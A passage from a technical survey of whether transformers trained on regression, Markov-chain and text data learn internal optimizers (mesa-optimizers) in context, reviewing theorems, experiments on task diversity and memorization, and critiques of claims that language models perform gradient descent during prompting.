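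Together, these assumptions reduce the training of two large matrices to the training of two numbers. Zheng and colleagues first write each coordinate of the prediction as a quadratic function of the weights, which makes the gradient manageable. They then show that the gradient is zero for every weight that starts at zero, because each term in it contains one of the products that average to zero. Those weights stay at zero, and the two blocks remain multiples of the identity.

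The numbers a and b change as if training were minimizing

(c₂ − c₁ab)² / 2c₁,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the data. This is the same kind of loss as ½(uv − 1)², the example used earlier for a single layer trained on regression. Gradient flow therefore reaches the minimum, where ab = c₂/c₁, unless a and b start in the trap from that example, at zero or at equal and opposite values. At the minimum, the layer performs one gradient step from zero on the squared error over the pairs.

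In simulations with sequences of 100 items and five coordinates, ab converged to the predicted value from three different starting points. Zheng and colleagues also tried fully random starting weights, which the theorem does not cover. The weights kept their diagonal pattern, although the step size could now differ between coordinates, and the predictions were no better or worse than before.

### Why the prediction is one fifth of the true value

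A layer can converge to a gradient step and still predict poorly. When the first items are normally distributed and the training sequences are long, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next value, and longer prompts don't improve it.

The reason is easiest to see for a single coordinate that starts at x. The coordinate moves around a circle at a constant distance from the center, so its squared size is x² at every step. Over a long sequence, products of different coordinates average to about zero because the coordinates move at different speeds. A gradient step from zero then predicts the true next value multiplied by ab·x². The ideal value of ab is therefore 1/x², which varies from sequence to sequence, but ab is fixed in the weights.

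The best compromise is therefore the value of ab that minimizes the average of the squared error for this coordinate, x²(1 − ab·x²)². That value is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For a normal distribution with variance 1, those averages are 3 and 15, so ab is 1/5. Since x² averages 1, the average prediction is a fifth of the right size. Changing the variance changes ab but not this fraction.

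The compromise is so low because a few sequences with large starting values dominate the average error, and a larger step would badly overshoot on them. For the same reason, "one fifth" understates how well the layer does. The layer removes 60% of the squared error that always predicting zero would leave, because it does best on large values, where most of the error is. It does worse than predicting zero only for coordinates that start more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, roughly one in 600. The layer meets the weak definition of an optimizer on nearly all of its data, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

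In the regression studies, a long prompt contained many independent inputs. Their average squared size was close to the same known value in every prompt, so one stored step size could be nearly right for all of them. Here, the first item determines the whole sequence, so a longer sequence only repeats the same x². Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer can recover the true sequence only under a much stronger condition on the data. The condition holds, for example, when the first item has a single nonzero coordinate that always equals c or −c, because x² is then c² in every sequence and a fixed step is enough.

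Training can also fail to produce plain gradient descent. If the first item is always a list of ones, the data condition fails, and Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer does not converge to the one-step construction. It does converge if the researchers block the gradients of the off-diagonal weights. In their simulations without this restriction, the important matrices gained nonzero off-diagonal entries but kept strong diagonals, which they interpret as something like preconditioned gradient descent. The negative result is stronger evidence against describing the layer as exactly plain gradient descent than against calling it a weak mesa-optimizer.

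### Noise, depth and other rules

*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single layer faces a similar limit on noisy sequences, even though noise makes the first item's influence fade, so the sequence no longer keeps its initial size. In these sequences, each item is w times the previous one plus noise, with w between 0 and 1. If the noise has variance 1, the items eventually have variance 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 for w = 0.5 and 5.26 for w = 0.9. The ideal step sizes are therefore about 0.75 and 0.19, so the right step size depends on w, the quantity the layer is trying to estimate.

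Their layer has somewhat more freedom than a single step size, but it still can't eliminate the error for every w. With an endless prompt, its prediction is correct only where a straight line in w crosses the curve w − w³, which can happen for at most two values of w between 0 and 1. Cole and colleagues also prove that a deeper linear transformer can come close to least squares if its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Their proof constructs the weights using an iteration much like the one that turned 3 into 0.6, and does not establish whether training would find them.

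The evidence that training makes good use of depth is mixed. The six-layer linear network from 2023 came close to least squares. But *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) compared trained linear networks of one to six layers with gradient descent, allowing one step per layer at a well-chosen step size. The shallower networks kept up, while beyond three layers gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. A full transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers did better than gradient descent, which shows that it wasn't limited to plain gradient descent.

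Sander and colleagues also found a different rule when they didn't supply the pairs. With paired tokens, one gradient step is the best their layer can do if its weights are diagonal and the first item is a list of ones. With single items and suitable positional information, the layer can instead predict noiseless data perfectly by using a trigonometric formula to work out the rotation from the last two items. Two items are enough because one step around a circle determines the angle. The layer still estimates the hidden rule from the prompt, but it doesn't fit the whole sequence, and noise in the last two items would affect it directly.

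Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, gave a linear attention layer several short sequences that switch between two discrete states, with new switching probabilities for each prompt. Even for sequences of length two, the best layer needs weights that the one-step construction sets to zero. For longer sequences, they could calculate the best solution in an enlarged set of parameters, but finding layer weights that reproduce it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently in every case. This result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so gradient descent might still find weights that are nearly as good. The researchers also describe some deeper networks as preconditioned gradient descent on several objectives at once, but they chose the form of those networks' weights in advance.

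A network doesn't need a solver if every sequence follows the same rule. In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a series in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of recent values plus noise. The best predictor stores those weights. A linear attention layer can't apply them directly, because every term in its output multiplies three numbers from the series, and random variation in the extra factors adds error. They prove that the layer is always worse than the best linear formula for a finite series, and that the gap shrinks no faster than one over the length of the series.

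Softmax attention can avoid that problem by concentrating on one item. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) proves that, for suitable random walks, gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to put nearly all its attention on the previous item and apply a transition rule stored in its weights. Training from zero weights fails when the probability that governs the walk is exactly 0 or 1. The trained network selects the previous item much as the first layer did in the 2023 experiments, but it never estimates the rule from the sequence. A transformer that attends to the previous item therefore does not necessarily contain a solver.

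## Networks that memorize their training tasks instead

Most of the networks described so far were trained on a new task in every prompt, with new coefficients or a new matrix. If training draws on a limited set of tasks, a network may be able to store them and predict by working out which one a prompt comes from. This gives a lower training loss than any general method, but it fails on tasks outside that set. The same architecture and training procedure can therefore produce either a general solver or something closer to a lookup table.

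### Ridge regression and the average over stored tasks

Suppose there are M training tasks, each a list of coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels carry noise of variance σ². As before, S is the matrix of summed squares and products of the example inputs, and b is the sum of inputs times labels. Ridge regression predicts with the coefficients

w = (S + σ²I)⁻¹b,

where I is the identity matrix. No method has a lower expected error when every prompt has new coefficients, and the formula doesn't refer to the training tasks at all.

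The alternative is a weighted average of the stored tasks,

w = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with each pₘ proportional to exp(−Eₘ/2σ²).

Here Eₘ is the sum of squared errors that task m makes on the examples, and the weights add up to one. By Bayes' rule, this average is the best prediction when the prompt comes from one of the M tasks, all equally likely beforehand, so a network that fully minimized its training loss would have to compute it. A general solver therefore does not fully minimize the training loss when the number of tasks is finite.

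For example, let the stored slopes be 1 and −1 and the noise variance be 1. On the two-point prompt (1, 2), (2, 3), the slope 1 has a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the slope −1 has a total of 9 + 25 = 34. Their weights are proportional to e⁻¹ and e⁻¹⁷, so the weighted average is almost exactly 1, while ridge regression gives 8/6.

| Examples | Best-fitting slope | Ridge regression | Average of stored slopes |
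|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 (stored) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 1.6 (new) | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.2), (2, 0.4) | 0.2 (new) | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| The same two examples, ten times over | 0.2 (new) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The average does better than ridge regression when the prompt comes from a stored slope. It does badly on the new slope of 0.2, and extra examples make it worse because they only add to the evidence for 1 over −1. Ridge regression gets closer to 0.2 with more examples.

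### The number of tasks at which behavior switches

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks and compared the resulting transformers with both predictors. Each task had eight coefficients, each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main network had eight layers and saw 128 million sequences in training. The inputs and noise were always new, so only the tasks repeated.

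With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched the error of the stored-task average, which was very low on training tasks and high on new ones. With more tasks, the network moved toward ridge regression. The stored-task average also approaches ridge regression as the stored tasks fill the space of possible tasks more densely, but the network reached it with far fewer tasks.

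The researchers then gave the network two and four times as much data on the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra data moved its predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it helped the network memorize the tasks. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, the extra data moved its predictions closer to ridge regression, even though the stored-task average would have given a lower training loss. Lack of exposure can't easily explain this, because even in the shortest runs the network had seen each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

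A network that stored all the tasks imprecisely might also do fairly well on new ones. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the stored-task average by replacing each task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the blurred average, which is good evidence that it had learned a more general rule. The weights also support this conclusion, since networks trained on many tasks ended up closer to networks trained on unlimited tasks than those trained on few tasks did. The study did not look for the mechanism.

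### General solutions that fade with more training

Below the threshold, a network can behave like a general solver for part of its training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this effect, which Panwar and colleagues had noticed in 2024. They trained two-layer transformers, again on tasks with eight coefficients. Networks with up to 128 tasks ended close to the stored-task average, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. (These numbers are not directly comparable with the threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵, because Raventós and colleagues classified networks by the direction in which more data moved them.)

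With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialized. Stopping such a run early would have produced a general solver instead of the memorizing network that resulted from full training.

Similar fading occurs outside regression. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, followed by a query from one of the same two classes. Because each class kept the same label throughout training, the network could either copy the label from the matching example or recall it from training. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers swapped the two labels in test prompts. Early in training, the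 network mostly gave the label shown in the prompt, but after about 20 million sequences it mostly gave the label it had learned.

The final strategy still used the prompt, because the network could recall a label only if the label appeared there. It also reused much of the earlier circuit. The second layer copied a label from the prompt under both strategies, while heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Singh and colleagues put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, and almost all of those versions behaved as they had before. The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but share the second, and the researchers found that learning one helped the other emerge.

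They also made the general strategy last by changing the data so that the query was identical to one of the examples, not just from the same class. Copying a label is much simpler than least squares, so we learn more from this experiment about why strategies fade than about optimizers. It shows that fading depends on how well the competing strategies fit the data.

### Why the general solution can come first

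A network that ends up memorizing has found a lower training loss than the general solution offers, so the eventual switch isn't surprising. It is less obvious why the general solution appears at all. Carroll and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In the theory of Bayesian inference that they draw on, a simpler solution is favored over a more accurate one as long as

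(ln n)/n > (difference in loss)/(difference in complexity),

where n is the number of data points. If the loss differs by 0.01 and the complexity by 10, the preference switches at about 9,100 data points. If the loss differs by only 0.001, it switches at about 117,000. Adding tasks shrinks the loss advantage of memorizing and increases its complexity, and both changes delay the switch.

Carroll and colleagues measured complexity by how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The complexity of memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge solution around the point where fading began, as the theory requires. But it unexpectedly stopped increasing above 32 tasks. The theory also describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, and it implies that ridge regression should always be replaced by memorization eventually. Their networks trained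 on many tasks never stopped using ridge regression, and the researchers could not explain why.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions. They modeled a network's output as a mixture of the general and memorizing predictors, whose shares depend on their loss, their complexity and the amount of training. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. With three fitted constants, the mixture explained about 97% of the variance in the predictions of networks trained on regression. They also predicted that the time until a network switches to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which matched their experiments. However, a mixture that reproduces a network's outputs need not correspond to two separate mechanisms inside it.

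Two recent papers use a derivation instead of fitted constants. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) studied documents whose words come at random from one of D topics, each with its own probabilities for K possible words. The general predictor adds one to each word's count so far and divides by the total. A network can learn it as a table of K² numbers, whereas specializing requires learning roughly D × K probabilities. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is 1,024 numbers versus 16,384. A network can therefore learn the general predictor from much less data, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of topics. Small transformers matched both predictions closely, but the researchers don't prove that their argument for the general predictor applies to a trained transformer.

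Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, instead treat the general solution as an unfinished version of the memorizing one. With stored slopes of 1 and −1 and noise variance 1, the stored-task average simplifies to

w = tanh(b),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. Near zero, tanh(b) is approximately b, and multiplying b by a constant is exactly what a gradient step from zero does. A learner that has picked up only the straight-line part of the curve therefore performs a gradient step. When it learns the bends as well, it starts to pull every prompt toward one of the two stored slopes.

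Turnbull and Simon derived this order of learning for kernel regression, a method that uses fixed features instead of learning its own. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution. They trained a network with fixed random features on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in all directions. The network learned to predict well on new tasks and had not memorized the original four even after a billion sequences.

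They then trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on sets of 256 tasks. Memorization set in later when they reduced the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. When they removed the kurtosis, the transformer kept generalizing until training ended. Since the number of tasks was the same each time, this is strong evidence that the number alone doesn't determine whether a transformer memorizes.

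### A race between circuits, then a limit on storage

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits behind both kinds of solution. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which move between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities.

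The general circuit is an induction head that averages over all the matches, so it predicts from how often each state has followed the current one. A lookup and a solver give the same answer here, unlike in the regression studies. If each state is a vector with a single 1 and nine 0s, the least-squares prediction of the next state is exactly these observed frequencies. The circuit therefore meets the weak definition of a mesa-optimizer.

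Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds:

| Number of chains | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorizes the chains and never forms the general circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The general circuit forms, then gives way to memorization |
| More than about 7,000 | The general circuit appears to last indefinitely |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the general circuit develops compared with the memorizing one. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer as the number grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, which strengthens its training signal. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the general circuit's learning, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing.

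Near this threshold, the random seed determines whether a network forms the general circuit during training. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their seeds, some formed the circuit early and the rest had not formed it by the end of training. Gradient descent therefore doesn't reliably produce the general circuit with a training set of this size.

A network trained on many chains does develop an induction head, and the study gives a reason that bears on the 2019 worry about half-built algorithms. An induction head needs one layer to attend to the previous state and another to match states, and to a first approximation neither is useful without the other. But in random chains, a state is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, so attending to the previous state helps the network a little even before any matching exists. A similar coincidence favors matching.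 When Gibson and colleagues removed the first of these patterns from the data, attention to the previous state developed more slowly, as their theory predicted. The two halves develop together because of weak patterns that have little to do with their eventual function. It is hard to say whether similar patterns would help more complicated algorithms develop.

The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. The estimate of 7,000 extrapolates from how quickly the general circuit's lifetime grew with the number of chains. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that networks memorized gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the capacity tenfold.

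### What the outcome depends on

The toy model from 2019 has a similar threshold. Building a searcher beats tuning a response to each situation once the number of situations, N, exceeds f(x)/x, where f(x) is the optimization needed to build the search and x is the number of bits it contributes. The threshold doesn't depend on P, the total optimization available. Diversity also mattered in the regression experiments, but there the threshold depended on the network and how it was trained.

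Raventós and colleagues found that a smaller, four-layer network switched from memorizing to general solving at between 2¹¹ and 2¹² training tasks, compared with between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ for their eight-layer network. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised its threshold, though widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found more memorization in networks with wider feed-forward layers. Extra capacity can therefore make a general solver less likely when the set of tasks is fixed. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems, but these results suggest that larger networks will be more likely to develop them only if the training data also becomes more varied.

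Regularization has the opposite effect. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the problem's dimension, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients.

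Researchers disagree about whether longer training eventually makes networks memorize. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long, found the same threshold, and concluded that training works differently on either side of it. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because even networks with many tasks moved slowly toward memorizing in their experiments, but their clearest evidence comes from estimating the mix of balls in an urn, not from regression. Cagnetta and Christensen think the general solver inevitably fades as the data grow unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. A storage limit like the one Gibson and colleagues propose would reconcile most of these findings, since a network can't switch to a solution it has no room for. If the network has room, a general solver may still last through any realistic amount of training, but this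 is a weaker kind of reliability than converging to one.

### Whether a memorizing network is itself an optimizer

The stored-task average scores each candidate by an explicit measure, its squared error on the examples. With enough data, it puts nearly all its weight on the stored task with the smallest error. In theory, this is closer to the 2019 definition's search through candidates than a closed-form least-squares solver is. It also measures how well a rule fits the examples, unlike the nearest-neighbor lookup that the weak definition excluded.

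Gibson and colleagues found a mechanism in their memorizing networks that weighs the evidence for each stored chain, though other mechanisms could have produced the same outputs. The first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, and the second layer's attention averages these codes over the sequence. A feed-forward network then combines the resulting vector with the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions followed that chain. Linear probes suggested that the vector represents the probability of each stored chain rather than the observed transition frequencies. Averaging is a natural way to compute these probabilities because the logarithm of a chain's likelihood is a sum over neighboring pairs.

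The objection that this is inference and not optimization would also apply to the general solver, because ridge regression is Bayesian inference too. Zhang and Xing (2026) draw that distinction for another architecture in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*. Cagnetta and Christensen reject the label "memorizing" because such a network stores the underlying tasks, not the training documents, and can handle new data from those tasks.

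On prompts from its training tasks, a network that works this way is a weak mesa-optimizer that chooses from a stored list of candidates rather than a continuous range. In Millidge's terms it is largely amortized, because training has already found the candidates and the network only chooses among them at run time. On new tasks it often does not meet the definition. For example, if the stored slopes are 1 and −1, the network's average of them starts at zero and moves to one of them as examples accumulate. If the true slope is between −0.5 and 0.5, this makes the fit worse than staying at zero. About 38% of slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution fall in that range.

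## Large language models trained on text

Ordinary text doesn't require a model to solve a new regression problem in every document, but language models trained on it still get better at many tasks when the prompt contains examples. One explanation is that training has given them solvers like those in the small networks. In the best-known version of this idea, which goes further than the regression studies did, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that GPT-style models perform gradient descent on themselves during the forward pass. They compared the effect to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of one task. However, the changes exist only in the activations, the vectors that pass between layers, and the stored weights stay the same.

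### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The argument starts from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W. Gradient descent on some examples changes W by a sum of products, each combining an example's input xᵢ with an error signal eᵢ. For a new input x, the change adds

ΔW x = Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ·x)

to the layer's output. This is linear attention, with the old inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query.

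Dai and colleagues applied the same algebra in reverse. They dropped the softmax from a language model's attention layer and split its output into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples:

output = W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + ΔW) q.

Here W₀ is the matrix the layer would apply to the query vector q without any examples, and ΔW is the sum of the products of the examples' values and keys. They called the values "meta-gradients" and concluded that the examples update the model.

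The original calculation was gradient descent because each eᵢ came from an error, so the change reduced a loss. The reversal drops this condition, since vᵢ in the attention layer is whatever the value matrix produces. With keys of 1 and 2 and values of 2 and 3, the sum is 8, which matches the gradient step for the two-point prompt (1, 2), (2, 3). With values of 7 and −4, the sum is −1, which is equally an "update" but moves the slope away from the best fit of 1.6. The claim about GPT therefore depends on evidence that training has made the values behave like errors.

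### How similar are prompting and fine-tuning?

Dai and colleagues looked for such evidence in two pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. On six text classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, they compared the effects of putting up to 32 labeled examples in the prompt with the effects of fine-tuning the model on the same examples.

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
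|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | None given |
| Similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

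The researchers also listed four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share: both perform gradient descent, use the same examples, take them in the same order and act through attention. But the first only restates the algebra, and the other three follow from how they set up the fine-tuning, which changed only the key and value matrices and trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt.

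The measured similarities are weak evidence, although they were not fixed in advance in this way. Identical directions would score 1, and any two changes that make a model better at the same task will probably resemble each other more than random changes do. The high percentages in the first row partly reflect how accurate prompting was. The smaller model averaged 75.5% accuracy over the six tasks when prompted, so prompting would have corrected many of the same answers as fine-tuning even if the two methods had nothing in common. On SST2, a sentiment task, the prompted model was right on 92.7% of all examples and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected.

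Fine-tuning was also much less effective than prompting. On SST2, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%. The gain from prompting was more than six times as large, which should not happen if prompting works by carrying out this kind of fine-tuning internally.

Dai and colleagues also argued from an experiment in which they added a momentum-like term to attention, by analogy with gradient descent. The change raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the new term also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't show that attention was performing gradient descent.

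### Scores from untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a control, a model of the same design with random weights. This model has learned nothing, so a learned optimizer can't explain any similarity it shows. For changes to attention outputs, the average similarity score over five tasks was 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. A model with only its embeddings and normalization layers trained scored higher, at 0.124.

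For changes in attention within the query, the average similarity was 0.22 in the trained model and 0.15 in the untrained one, so training may have contributed something to it. But the scores for attention outputs, which affect the prediction more directly, are no evidence that training taught the model to imitate fine-tuning.

Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the vector for the model without examples. Suppose that vector, z, already has length 1, and two unrelated random changes r and r′ each double the length of the output. After scaling, the two differences are

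(r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2.

Both vectors contain −z/2, so they point partly in the same direction, and their similarity is 0.25 even though the changes are unrelated. This is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average score for fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The network's structure also gives a reason to doubt the strong claim. In a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer only through that layer and the ones before it. But in ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers after it, which haven't yet run when the forward pass reaches that layer.

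Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which each layer predicts the next token and learns only from its own error. Average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention. These scores are still low, and the researchers could not rule out that the variant scored better for unrelated reasons, such as its larger updates.

None of this is evidence against the solvers in the regression studies, which perform gradient descent on a small linear model of the data in the prompt. Computing that model's gradient takes only a few multiplications. Dai and colleagues considered the gradient of the whole language model with respect to its own weights, which is far more complicated. A language model could therefore contain a weak mesa-optimizer even if it fails to imitate its own fine-tuning.

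### Tests against real gradient descent

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They used one to eight examples from four classification datasets and fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next tokens the two methods shared, and how closely the probabilities of those shared tokens agreed.

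Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two prompts with the same examples in a different order gave much more similar predictions than prompting and fine-tuning did. This is good evidence that prompting doesn't have the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because most pairs of fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training also had little overlap.

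Shen and colleagues intended the single-layer comparison to test whether the large model contains a smaller one. They chose the value matrices based on earlier constructions, but could not search every possible subset of the weights. A solver also doesn't have to keep its estimate in a weight matrix, since it can correct the labels instead. Fine-tuning a value matrix to predict text is therefore a poor substitute for fitting a line to the prompt.

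Shen and colleagues also argued that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. On the two-point prompt, steps of size 0.1 then give a slope of 0.72 in one order and 0.74 in the other. Shen and colleagues had tested two such sequential methods and found that prompting was still significantly more sensitive to order. That rules out a close match with the methods they tried, but order could also affect a solver's inputs, because earlier layers process the text differently when the examples are rearranged.

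Shen and colleagues' remaining objections concern the weights. The one-step construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMa's key and query matrices zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues also found that another model, GPT-J, kept its ability to learn from prompts while its weights continued to change in training. The ability therefore doesn't require one particular set of weights, but it could still come from a single algorithm, because many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

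### Recognizing a task and learning one

In the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the examples show that the task is translation, but not that "chien" means "dog". The model must have learned that in training. Similarly, worked examples in a trivia quiz don't contain the answer to the next question, and GPT-3 could answer most of the TriviaQA questions without any examples.

Researchers distinguish this task recognition from task learning, where the model learns a new relationship from the examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that recognition explains why fine-tuning did so badly in their tests. With eight examples, its accuracy was 36% to 49% on the four datasets. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, comparable to prompting with only a few. If a prompt mainly identifies a task the model can already do, a few examples may be enough, whereas fine-tuning on so few tends to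 overfit.

Recognition resembles what the memorizing networks did when they chose among stored tasks. Xie and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for language models, in which the model infers a hidden task from the examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists imitation of gradient descent as one of two main theoretical accounts of in-context learning. A mechanism that scores stored tasks by how well they fit the examples could meet the weak definition of a mesa-optimizer, but it wouldn't be a regression solver. Success on familiar tasks can't show that a model contains a regression solver.

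Numerical regression with random coefficients is a better test because the model can't recall the coefficients and has to get them from the prompt. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) contrasts regression with language tasks when discussing shuffled labels. In a language task, the model can still use the meanings of the words, but in a regression task, the shuffled numbers generally no longer follow any linear rule. Even in regression, a model may recognize that the relationship is linear and then only have to learn the coefficients.

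### Regression from a text prompt

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave this kind of problem to 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For the linear problems, each prompt listed 50 examples of numerical inputs and their output as text, then ended with a new set of inputs. The researchers told the models to reply with only the output, so the models could not write out a calculation first.

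In one test, only one of three inputs affected the output. The average errors over 100 randomly generated problems were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Gradient boosting and random forests are standard methods that combine many decision trees, so they approximate a straight line with a series of steps. Beating them on a linear problem with 50 examples is a modest result, especially since they were run with default settings.

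Claude's result is impressive because it came close to the best that the data allowed. The researchers had rounded the inputs to two decimals, which changes each one by 0.0025 on average. With coefficients averaging 50, this alone would cause an error of about 0.125, so rounding probably accounts for nearly all of linear regression's error.

This test doesn't require least squares, though. The data had no noise, so a model that identified which input mattered could work out the line from two examples and ignore the other 48. Across the four linear tests, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 consistently did better than nearest-neighbor methods, which is evidence against a simple lookup, but they could have either fitted all the examples or used a shortcut. Noisy examples would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because a line through any two of them would then be unreliable.

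The models also handled some curved relationships. Claude 3 did better than every standard method except linear regression with added polynomial terms on Friedman #2, a problem with four inputs and a complicated formula. The researchers also designed their own wavy curve so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training, and eight of the ten best methods on it were language models. That curve was smooth and had only one input, so interpolating between neighboring examples would also do well on it. The models did poorly when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, but they generally still did better than simple guesses such as the average.

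These results show that at least some language models can compute a new numerical rule from a prompt, even though nobody built them for regression. One would expect these results if the models contained weak mesa-optimizers, but they don't show what procedure the models use. Asking the models doesn't help much, because Vacareanu and colleagues found that the reasoning some models gave sometimes didn't lead to the number they had predicted.

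*Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a personal blog post, describes an informal experiment that gave regression problems to Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained probes on several layers to look for signs of standard methods such as nearest neighbors and kernel regression. The probes found no strong evidence of any of these methods, and the post concludes that there was no clear evidence of mesa-optimization. This result is only weak evidence against mesa-optimization, since the model might use an approximate method that the probes weren't designed to detect, or different methods for different prompts.

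### Examples as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gave a more exact form to the idea that a prompt changes a model's weights. It showed that one can remove the examples from a prompt and get the same output by changing the weights of the feed-forward network that follows attention. Unlike the algebra of Dai and colleagues, the result doesn't require dropping the softmax.

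Let a be the attention output for the query without the examples, and let δ be the amount by which the examples change it. If the next layer multiplies by W, the smallest change of weights that makes up for the missing examples is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This is easy to check when each vector is a single number. Suppose the weight W is 2 and the examples raise the attention output from 3 to 5, so the layer produces 2 × 5 = 10. Without the examples, the attention output is 3, and the layer produces 10 if its weight is 10/3.

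The required change depends on the query. If the same examples raise the attention output for a second query from 1 to 4, the weight has to become 8 instead of 10/3. Fine-tuning on the examples would instead give one new set of weights for all queries. As long as a isn't zero, the formula works for any weights, trained or untrained, and for any prompt, whether or not it contains something to learn.

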